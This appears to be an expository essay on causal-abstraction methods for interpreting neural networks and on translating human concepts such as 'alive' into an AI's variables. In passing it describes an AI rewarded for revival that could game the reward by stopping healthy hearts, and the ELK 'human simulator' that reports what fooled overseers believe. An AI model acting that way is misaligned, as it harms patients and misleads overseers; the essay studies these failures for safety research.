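For each model and layer, searches for an alignment with 64, 128 and 256 directions gave similar results. Up to layer 4 the separate numbers fitted well, and at layer 11 only the total did. In between, every hypothesis except the total was partly accurate. X + Y fitted best among the pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

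The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but we learn little from this, because copying the total from the source produces the source's answer. The test therefore succeeds for any part of the activity that carries the whole effect of the input. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model.

If accuracy is 70% at a middle layer, the hypothesis could be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or it could be misleading for all of them. In 2020 and 2021, Atticus Geiger and others dealt with this by looking for the largest set of inputs on which one high-level model held exactly, meaning that every swap between two inputs in the set succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues tolerate some failures and allow more than one model.

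### One high-level model for each block of inputs

A combined model starts from several high-level models, M₁, …, Mₖ, with the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. We divide the possible inputs into blocks Δ₁, …, Δₖ, one for each model. A variable P that belongs to Mⱼ then works as follows:

P = its usual value in Mⱼ, if the input is in Δⱼ; otherwise P = ∅.

The null value ∅ means that the variable is not in use, like "no home" in the bank example. The output follows the formula of whichever model covers the input. For example, Pîslar and colleagues imagine a network that adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger. The result resembles a Bayesian multinet.

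A greedy procedure finds the blocks:

1. For each model, swap every pair of inputs in both directions. The pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, ½ if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. For each model, rank the inputs by how many others they swap well with. Add them to a set in that order while the average score of the pairs in the set stays at or above a threshold.
3. Give the largest of these sets to its model, remove those inputs and repeat with the rest.
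4. Leave whatever remains to the trivial model.

An explanation's faithfulness is its average score, and its strength is the share of inputs that the trivial model does not cover. In a worked example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one model covers five inputs with a faithfulness of 0.45. No swaps succeed among the other three, so the trivial model covers them and the strength is 5/8. Increasing strength tends to lower faithfulness. Leaving every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. If one informative model covers every input instead, the explanation has full strength, but some swaps usually fail.

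Pîslar and colleagues applied this to layer 7 on the addition task. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combining X or Y with X + Y covered more inputs than any of those variables alone. Combining Z with either Y + Z or X + Z also covered more inputs than either variable in the pair alone. Combining all the models covered the most. At a threshold of 0.8, the single models did as well as the combinations.

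Their other task was to evaluate expressions of the form

OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)),

where X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP is either "not" or nothing. This gives 64 inputs. A network could work from the inside out, or it could first push the outer "not" inwards by De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y". The hypotheses began to differ at layer 10. With perfect faithfulness, each single variable covered half the inputs or fewer. Combining OP₂(X) with either X or OP₂ covered 75%, and combining OP₂ with OP₁(OP₂(X)) covered 88%. Taken at face value, the last result means that layer 10 treats OP₂ as a separate quantity on some inputs, while on others it has already applied both negations to X. At a threshold of 0.8, every model covered all 64 inputs.

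### What an alignment with no effect would score

Combinations should cover more inputs than single models, because the procedure gives the best single model its block first and a further model can only add to it. Even a single leftover input always fits, because there is no other input to swap it with. The important questions are therefore how much the second model adds and what baseline to compare that amount with.

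One useful comparison is an alignment that uses directions with no influence on the network's output. OP₂(X) is true for 32 of the 64 inputs. Copying its value from one of these inputs to another leaves the value the same, so the high-level model predicts no change in the output. Swapping the directions doesn't change the network's output either, so every swap among these inputs succeeds. The alignment is therefore perfectly faithful on half the inputs, although its directions represent nothing.

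We can add a second do-nothing alignment, for OP₂. OP₂ is "not" in 16 of the 32 remaining inputs. This alignment also predicts no change for swaps among those 16, so they form another perfect block. The total is now 48 inputs, or 75%.

| Variables | Share covered at layer 10 | Share that do-nothing alignments can cover |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | Half or less | Half |
| OP₂(X) with X or OP₂ | 75% | 75% |
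| OP₁(OP₂(X)) with OP₂ | 88% | 75% |

Only the last combination does better than alignments with no effect. The others may still have had an effect, since the real alignments got at least 80% of swaps right over all 64 inputs, compared with about 75% for an alignment with no effect for any of these variables. But the 75% coverage is not evidence that the network switches between two variables.

The addition test is harder to pass by accident. Each number has ten possible values, so a do-nothing alignment for X covers only the 100 inputs (10%) that share one value of X. With a second do-nothing alignment, for X + Y, coverage rises to 19%.

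The experiments have two other limitations. Pîslar and colleagues built the blocks from all 1,000 sums and all 64 expressions and scored them on the same inputs, so the results don't show that the blocks would help with new inputs. Each block is also a list of inputs with no description in words; the split by the size of X was only an illustration. Anyone using the explanation has to look up each input to find out which concept applies, and can't do that for an input that isn't listed.

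### Blocks that people can describe

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find an alignment, and connect two inputs if the swap succeeds in both directions. They then look for a large block of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finding the largest perfectly connected block is NP-hard in general, so they use a greedy search too. They then train a classifier to predict which block a new input belongs to.

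One experiment gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, prompts that listed ten groups of things, such as a person filling a cup with beer, and then asked about one group. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer using that group's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs swapped correctly in both directions. The well-explained block consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, while the fourth to ninth groups fell outside it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by checking each position separately, whereas this experiment found it from the swap results alone.

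This block has a short description that works on new prompts. When Li and colleagues selected prompts with the rule "first three or last", 90% of swaps succeeded. Selecting them with a classifier based on the model's internal features raised this to 98%. A do-nothing alignment could not have achieved this, because a swap between the first group and the last should change the answer. The position of the group is therefore a good concept for Gemma-2-2B in a context we can recognise beforehand. The experiment doesn't identify the concept that would work for the middle groups.

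A second experiment shows that swaps can succeed within a describable block even if the alignment has not found the concept. Li and colleagues looked for where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B represents a city's language, using an alignment trained to leave the city's country, continent and time zone unchanged. Only 14.3% of swaps succeeded on held-out data, but about 98% succeeded among English-speaking cities, and likewise among Spanish-speaking ones. A classifier could also predict a new city's block with 90% accuracy. But copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so an alignment with no effect would do equally well. Swaps between cities with different languages are a better test, and most of those failed. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few large groups of cities without representing language in general.

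In their third experiment, an apparent change of concept turned out to be a missing variable. They trained GPT-2 small to work out

answer = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃,

where each of the three parts is true or false. Early in the computation they found an alignment for the answer with an accuracy of 0.78. The inputs fell into two blocks, depending on whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is false, the answer equals o₃, so a part of the network that carries only o₃ looks as if it carries the answer. When it is true, the answer is true whatever o₃ is. This is an ordinary context-specific independence, and it told the researchers which variable to add. With "o₁ and o₂" in the high-level model, they repeated the procedure and recovered the whole computation. The network combines o₁ and o₂ first, although "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)" would always give the same answer.

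When a concept works on only some inputs, there are at least two explanations. The network may compute different things on different inputs, or it may compute the same thing on all of them, which our high-level model describes too coarsely. In the logic task, one model with the right variables covered all the inputs. Li and colleagues note that they have mostly tried the method on simple hypotheses with a single variable, and that someone has to propose the hypothesis first.

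### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

The experiments so far look for concepts along straight directions. Networks may also store information in more complicated ways, and the definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activity, then any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interchange interventions. A successful test would then not be evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

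The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activity at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable for real networks, and prove the second for transformers with random weights (leaving aside rounding).

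By the second assumption, the activity identifies the input exactly, so the proof can use a map that works out the input, computes the algorithm's variable from it, and writes the result in one coordinate. The spare coordinates record the input. A swap then combines the record of one input with the variable of another, which never happens naturally. The map can therefore translate this combination back into any activity we like, and by the third assumption some activity gives the output that the algorithm requires. The match with the algorithm comes from the map rather than the network. As with the equal inputs in the earlier puzzle, the freedom to choose the activity comes from states that the network never reaches by itself.

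Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and has to determine whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variables for the two comparisons were easy to find in early layers and much harder to find in the third. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The flexible maps still reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

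They then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. Flexible maps fitted it almost perfectly to models of every size with random weights. They also fitted it, though less well, to trained versions of the smallest models, which never learn the task. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted equally well before and after. The fit with straight directions improved roughly as the model's performance did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

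The network doesn't solve the task in these cases, so the accuracy must come from the map. This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. We may miss concepts that a network stores in another way if we look only for straight directions, but once we drop that restriction, we have no principled point at which to stop making the map more flexible.

In practice, flexible maps sometimes fail. One algorithm for the matching task starts by copying the first item, and even the non-linear map did no better than about 50% on it. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small. A map for the sentences also failed when they tested it on names that were not in its training data.

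### Splitting the inputs finely has the same effect

Dividing inputs into contexts gives us a similar freedom. Suppose we put every input in its own block. Each input can then be swapped only with itself, which changes nothing, so any high-level model has perfect faithfulness and full strength.

Even if we split the inputs only by the value of the proposed concept, the high-level model predicts no change for every swap within a block, so an alignment whose swaps have no effect matches every prediction. For a yes/no concept, this takes only two blocks. Pîslar and colleagues limit this by allowing each high-level model only one block. But two models with one block each can already cover a large share of the inputs, as the 75% figure shows, and there are more than 10³⁰ ways to distribute 64 inputs among three models.

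If each block can also have its own alignment, the alignments together form a single map, as in the sceptic's objection earlier. If each alignment uses straight directions, this map is made of flat pieces, and with enough pieces it can approximate a non-linear map as closely as we like. Requiring simple maps therefore doesn't help much if we can have as many contexts as we want. Pîslar and colleagues avoid this problem by learning each alignment once and keeping it the same for all inputs.

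We therefore have to limit the map and the contexts together. A context adds little complexity if it has a short description that we would have understood before seeing any swaps. "The question is about one of the first three groups or the last" is such a description, but a list of 48 expressions is not. We could also penalise each extra context, as researchers penalise labels when they score labelled graphs. A block should also contain several values of its concept, so that many of its swaps are supposed to change the answer. We can then report the accuracy on those swaps separately and compare it with the accuracy of an alignment that has no effect.

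### Simple maps can also mislead

Even a simple map can fit a concept that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an algorithm that uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, which makes no sense in English, but swaps can make the model look as if it does.

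We can see how with two coordinates. One records the subject's gender, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The other controls the verb, which is plural if this coordinate is above zero. Suppose "the man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" is at (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. Now take the diagonal direction (1, 1). Moving "the man" along it until its position on the diagonal matches that of "the woman" adds 1 to each coordinate. This gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The difference in gender has changed the verb, although neither coordinate influences the other in the model.

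Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that such a feature exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough, another direction controls the output, and the map can stretch directions as well as rotate them. Under stricter conditions, rotation alone is enough. In Pythia-1B, a map that rotated the activity and then stretched two of its coordinates made the verb depend strongly on gender.

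Nobody would seriously propose this rule, but more plausible concepts can mislead. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might track whether to carry a one into the tens column. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so if the model has such a variable, copying its value from the second sum to the first should give 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but a rotation with the extra stretch succeeded. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two coordinates it used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The coordinates can therefore control the answer even though the model hardly needs them to add. This test isn't conclusive either, because networks can sometimes make up for a deleted part.

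Researchers should therefore follow high swap accuracy with a deletion test in the same context, even when the map is simple and the context is well described. If deleting the alignment makes no difference, the network probably doesn't rely on the concept in that context.

### Swaps that the search has not used

Geiger, Harding and Icard replied to the theorem about flexible maps without disputing it. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that a loose enough definition makes almost any physical system run almost any program. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, because they think the map that Sutter and colleagues construct gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think the map lacks explanatory value, because an explanation should let us predict what a system will do on new inputs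 or after more training, and a map built case by case doesn't let us predict either.

Their example is a child who can tell when a pair of shapes and a pair of facial expressions either both match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we can expect the same success with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the child's concept of sameness applies only within a limited domain. They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues in which alignments with straight directions helped predict whether language models would solve unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

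This seems the best available answer, because it applies equally to flexible maps and to finely divided contexts. But the results depend heavily on how new the test cases are. The flexible maps of 2025 did well on new sentences with familiar names and badly on new names. Ordinary alignments can fail even when the test cases are less new than that. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition, using 1,024 pairs of problems for training. On 64 new pairs, the resulting alignments produced the right answer once for one version of the model and eight times for another.

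We can test more specifically whether the concept changes with the input. Suppose we think a network first computes X + Y on one block of inputs and Y + Z on another. Then overwriting the activity that represents X + Y should not change the answer on the second block, because X + Y is not in use there. If the answer does change, either the activity also carries something else or the network still uses X + Y outside the block we assigned it to. The procedure of Pîslar and colleagues does not check this, because it scores only swaps between inputs in the same block.

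## Can a human concept be tied to an AI's variables one context at a time?

Suppose we ask an AI to keep a room at 20 degrees, and its model of the world defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Later the AI replaces this model with a quantum one, which may contain nothing called an atom. A goal stated in the old model may have no definite meaning in the new one, a problem that de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. (An ontology is the stock of objects and states that a model of the world contains.)

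In de Blanc's main example, an agent believes its corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc looks for probabilistic maps in both directions between the old and new models, chosen so that each model predicts the other's predictions as well as possible. A computer search matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the agent could keep its goal. It matched the new middle place with the old second and third places, with probability about ½ each.

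The ½ would matter if the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old second place, because the new middle place would then count as half a success. A partial map could leave the middle place undefined and translate only the other four.

The same difficulty arises between a person's model and an AI's. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that what people value depends mostly on latent variables, which they infer instead of observing. For example, we may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be happy, and never find out whether they are. Some latent variables, such as trees, probably correspond to something in any good model, because examining one tree helps predict other trees. Other variables, such as ghosts, probably correspond to nothing. An AI may make wrong predictions if it uses our model, but our wishes may be undefined in its own.

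In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treat the human's and the AI's models of the world as Bayesian networks. In one example, an AI guards a diamond. The owner's network has a variable for the diamond's location, whose possible values are in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI's network has a variable for each point in space, which records what is there. To translate from the AI's network to the owner's, we search the points for the diamond and report which of the owner's options fits its position. Christiano and colleagues want a function like this for every variable in the human network, but say they cannot specify precisely what these functions should do, or explain why they should exist.

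These translations are meant to work everywhere, but Stuart Armstrong's work on "model splintering" gives a reason to doubt that they will. Splintering happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, as the ether did in physics. Armstrong notes in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that some older results remained correct without the ether, but physicists had to extend them into a new framework. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, that all concepts outside mathematics refer to bundles of correlated features. A concept fits less well when those correlations end. We might therefore try to translate a concept separately for each context in which its features stay correlated.

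### Is the patient alive?

Franklin and colleagues use the example of death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which worked because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain went along with it. Medical advances then made it possible for someone whose heart had stopped to be walking the next day. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People now generally define death as brain death, and if doctors could one day rebuild brains, the definition would have to change again.

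We can turn this into a small causal model, which leaves out most of the medicine. H is whether the heart is beating, M is whether a machine is circulating the blood, B is whether the brain can still function, and W is whether the patient can wake up:

H → B → W, with M → B

The brain depends on the heart only when the machine is off. When the machine is on, the arrow from H to B is vacuous, so a labelled graph gives that arrow the label (M = on).

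With the machine off, the heart and brain stop within minutes of each other. If we ignore those minutes, we can translate "alive" as "the heart is beating", which correctly predicts that stopping the heart leaves the patient unable to wake up. But the records from this context fit "the brain can function" equally well, just as either of two equal inputs could seem to control a network's output. The heart translation is also exact only for interventions that act through the heart. If an injury destroys the brain while the heart is still beating, we would wrongly classify the patient as alive.

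With the machine on, surgeons can stop the heart and the patient still wakes up later. A patient's prospects now depend on whether the brain is working, not on whether the heart is beating. In this context, "alive" therefore has to map to B instead of H.

However, B also works when the machine is off, so we could translate "alive" as B in both contexts and treat the heartbeat as only a convenient sign of life. So far, the example supports a single translation. The heart map is still useful if the brain is hard to observe.

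Now suppose doctors can rebuild a brain that has stopped working, and a patient is waiting for the procedure. B gives the answer "dead", yet the patient can wake up. If rebuilt patients wake with their memories and personality, everything people associate with being alive may depend on whether enough information survives to rebuild the brain. The AI's variable for that information would then be a good candidate for a new map. But if some patients wake up healthy and remember nothing, waking depends on one variable and recognising one's family depends on another. As in mode 2 of the machine with two dials, a concept that is right for one effect is wrong for the other. Experiments can show that the concept has split, but not which part should keep the name. Until people decide, we should leave the map undefined and have the AI report the two facts separately.

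| Context | Map for "alive" | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | The heart is beating, or the brain can function | Whether the two ever come apart |
| A machine circulates the blood | The brain can function | Whether stopping the heart changes the patient's prospects when the brain is intact |
| Doctors can rebuild a lost brain | None yet | Whether waking, memory and personality all depend on one variable |

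Christiano and colleagues would let an AI give no answer in the last context. They want it to answer only when the answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They think this may be enough for safety, because once it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. That is reasonable for an AI that has to warn us of disasters, but less helpful in a hospital, where ordinary medical progress can also make it unclear who is alive.

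Using two maps can cause trouble when the context changes. Suppose a patient's heart stopped 30 seconds ago and their brain is intact. The patient is dead according to the heart map. If we connect the machine and switch to the brain map, the patient counts as alive, although nothing has happened to the brain. An AI rewarded for bringing people back to life could therefore earn its reward by stopping healthy hearts and connecting machines. Using the brain map in both contexts removes this loophole.

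### Whose model contains the context?

We can rely on a local translation only if we can tell when its context applies. Whether we can tell depends on whether the context variable is in the human's model, the AI's, both or neither.

If both models include whether the machine is on, people can state the restriction in words: "when the machine is off, 'alive' means that the heart is beating." We can check this by intervening on the AI's variables in each context and comparing the results with the human model's predictions. But we also have to translate "the machine is on", and that translation must work in every context we use. Otherwise we would need a further context to interpret it.

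People may also not know the value of a variable that is in both models. Christiano and colleagues worry about a robber who steals a diamond and makes the camera show it still in place. This tampering makes the arrow from the diamond to the picture vacuous. They describe two ways an AI could answer "Is the diamond there?" A "direct translator" uses the AI's own variables for the diamond, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. In training, people can label only the cases they understand, and both methods give the right answer in all of those. The methods differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, who then can't supply the correct label. The rule "Trust the picture unless someone has tampered with the camera" is therefore very hard to check, even though it is easy to state.

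Now suppose only the human model contains the context. Hospital staff know which patients are in surgery, while the AI's model covers only signals from the patients' monitors. The staff can state the restriction, sort past cases by it, and check the translation separately for each group. If we can work out from the signals who is in surgery, we can build the missing variable from the AI's variables. Otherwise, someone has to tell the AI which patients are in surgery. That is a serious limitation when the AI compares plans, because nobody can yet label the patients in the futures it is comparing.

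The context may instead exist only in the AI's model. For example, the AI might sort unresponsive patients into two groups by a pattern of brain activity that doctors have never named, and our translation of "can recover" might work in only one group. Doctors couldn't state this restriction in their own terms, and the translation would seem to fail at random unless researchers found the AI's variable for the pattern. If they found it, they could sort patients by it and test the translation in each group, and doctors might eventually learn to recognise the pattern themselves.

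Finally, the context may be missing from both the human's model and the AI's. Before there were machines to circulate blood, doctors had no concept of a patient being connected to one, and an AI trained on the records of the time would have had no variable for it. The heart map would have passed every test on those records. Franklin and colleagues recommend testing AI systems on data that differ from the training data, and repeating the tests as the world and the systems' abilities change. Such tests can catch a failure only once the new context appears in the data. Until then, the best we can do is limit the translation to situations that resemble the ones we have tested.

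| Context variable is in | Can people state the restriction? | Can they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | Yes | Yes, if they can find out its value |
| Only the human's | Yes | On cases that people have labelled |
| Only the AI's | Not in their own terms | Yes, if they can find and read the variable |
| Neither | No | No, until failures reveal the context |

### When a single translation must exist

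For some concepts we can prove that a translation exists without looking inside the other model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains these with a latent variable of their own. The theorem uses three conditions:

1. Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
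2. Mediation: in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given that agent's latent variable. In other words, the latent variable accounts for everything that connects them.
3. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Alice's latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural. We can measure it in any portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from those in a distant one.

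Redundancy is enough because X₁ and X₂ both contain the value of Alice's variable, and everything they share has to go through Bob's variable, so his variable must contain that value too. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁, and Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. He could equally have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well.

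The theorem also holds approximately, with uncertainty measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss). If mediation is exact and either part of the world alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias tossed in two batches of 1,000. Seeing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most tosses in the other were heads, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

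### Natural in one context only

With the machine off, a heart monitor and a brain scan each show whether the patient is alive, so redundancy holds. If being alive also accounts for the connection between the two readings, it is a natural latent variable in this context. Any AI that agrees with us about the readings and explains their connection must then have variables that determine whether the patient is alive. With the machine on, the heart monitor no longer shows whether the patient is alive, so redundancy fails for this pair. It may still hold for another pair, such as today's brain scan and the patient's behavior next week.

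Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to any probability distribution, including the distribution within one context, although they do not divide the world into contexts themselves. But we have to check mediation again in each context, because fixing a context can create new dependences, as it did among heart patients.

As with approximate abstraction, an average can hide a context in which the conditions fail. Suppose that 1% of patients are on the machine, that half of these are alive, and that their heartbeat is no guide to which half. Let X₁ be the heart reading together with whether the machine is on, and let X₂ be a brain scan that always shows whether the patient is alive. X₁ leaves no uncertainty about the other 99% of patients and one bit about those on the machine, so the average is

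0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits.

Bob may use X₁ as his latent variable, and then we can't learn anything from it about which patients on the machine are alive. It would still look like an excellent translation, because by the theorem Bob's variable leaves at most 0.02 bits of uncertainty about who is alive.

The theorem also concerns predictions, not interventions. We can compute total cholesterol from HDL and LDL, but it is still a bad causal variable for heart disease. A concept we want to act on must also meet the abstract invariance condition, at least in the context where we act.

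### One translation or several?

Wentworth and Lorell begin with evidence that different minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have most of the concept before they hear the word. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can merge parts of different networks. If words mostly refer to natural latent variables, a single translation between human concepts and an AI's variables will often be available across contexts. Such a translation is also easier to test than a set of local ones, because a failure in any context counts against it.

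Natural latent variables do not always exist. An exact one must be a quantity that we can calculate from either X₁ or X₂ alone, always with the same result, and it must account for all the dependence between them. A person and an AI may also disagree about some observations, or one of them may have no variable that explains the dependence. Local translation requires less, because the conditions have to hold only in the context where we use the concept.

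Local maps might also be simpler, because they can leave out any variable whose arrows are vacuous in the context. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity during training to get an honest translator, since looking up the diamond in the AI's network seems simpler than simulating a whole person. But the lookup can become more complicated as the AI's network grows, while the simulated person stays the same size. They found that this can happen even if the translator only has to answer a single narrow category of questions. A local map would face the same problem, though perhaps only with larger networks.

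It therefore makes sense to start with a single translation and split it only when a context we can recognise changes which of the AI's variables have the concept's effects. For the patient, we would use brain function whether the machine is on or off, and look for another translation only when doctors can rebuild brains.

### When do two maps serve the same concept?

If "alive" has one map in one context and a different map in another, we need a reason to say that both maps pick out the same concept. One possible reason is that what they pick out has the same causal role in each context. With the machine off, a heartbeat goes with being able to wake up, and a lack of oxygen ends both. With the machine on, the same is true of brain function.

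Christiano and colleagues use causal roles to handle concepts that are missing from an AI's model. Imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI whose model contains viruses instead. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces this pattern and these people call it "miasma". If someone had poisoned the guests, the pattern would be the same, but the AI should not call the cause miasma. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, because the theory of miasma is not detailed enough to settle every case.

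The poisoner example shows that the causes have to match, as well as the effects being similar. In another of their examples, a man asked for the capital of France says "Paris". If a tiny machine had replaced part of his brain and produced the answer, he would say the same word, but it would be wrong to explain this by what he learned at school.

Two different maps between models can both match every cause and effect. In de Blanc's corridor, the two models share the actions "left" and "right" and the signals for the two ends. Without these shared labels, a map that swapped left and right throughout would fit just as well, and the agent might go to the wrong end. A single human judgment, such as "this is the right-hand end", would rule that map out.

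Agreement with human judgments is not enough to show that two maps serve one concept. The human simulator also agrees with what people say, so it goes wrong whenever they are fooled. A trained classifier can likewise agree with people's labels for the wrong reason. Franklin and colleagues describe one that seemed to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images but actually detected chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. It was therefore useless for patients who had not yet been treated.

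We therefore need both people's judgments and causal role. People's judgments about cases they fully understand can show which causes and effects belong to the concept, and causal role can extend it to cases they can't judge. We should also compare the maps where their contexts overlap, as the pathologist's overlapping networks allowed comparisons between groups of diseases. For example, the heart map and the brain map disagree about the patient whose heart stopped 30 seconds ago, and once the patient has woken up, most people would side with the brain map. If people who know all the facts still disagree, as they might about the rebuilt patients, someone has to decide. Franklin and colleagues note that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts for new situations.

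For a neural network, we could test whether "alive" plays the same causal role in two contexts with an interchange intervention between them. We would find one map for "alive" in stories about patients without machines and another in stories about patients on life support. Then we would read the value "dead" from one type of story using its map and write it into the other type using the other map. If both maps pick out the same concept, the continuation should change from a recovery to a funeral. The experiments on GPT-2 did not try this, and Wentworth and Lorell, de Blanc, and Christiano and colleagues report no experiments on trained networks. The evidence for translating a human concept one context at a time therefore still consists of theorems and invented examples like the patient.
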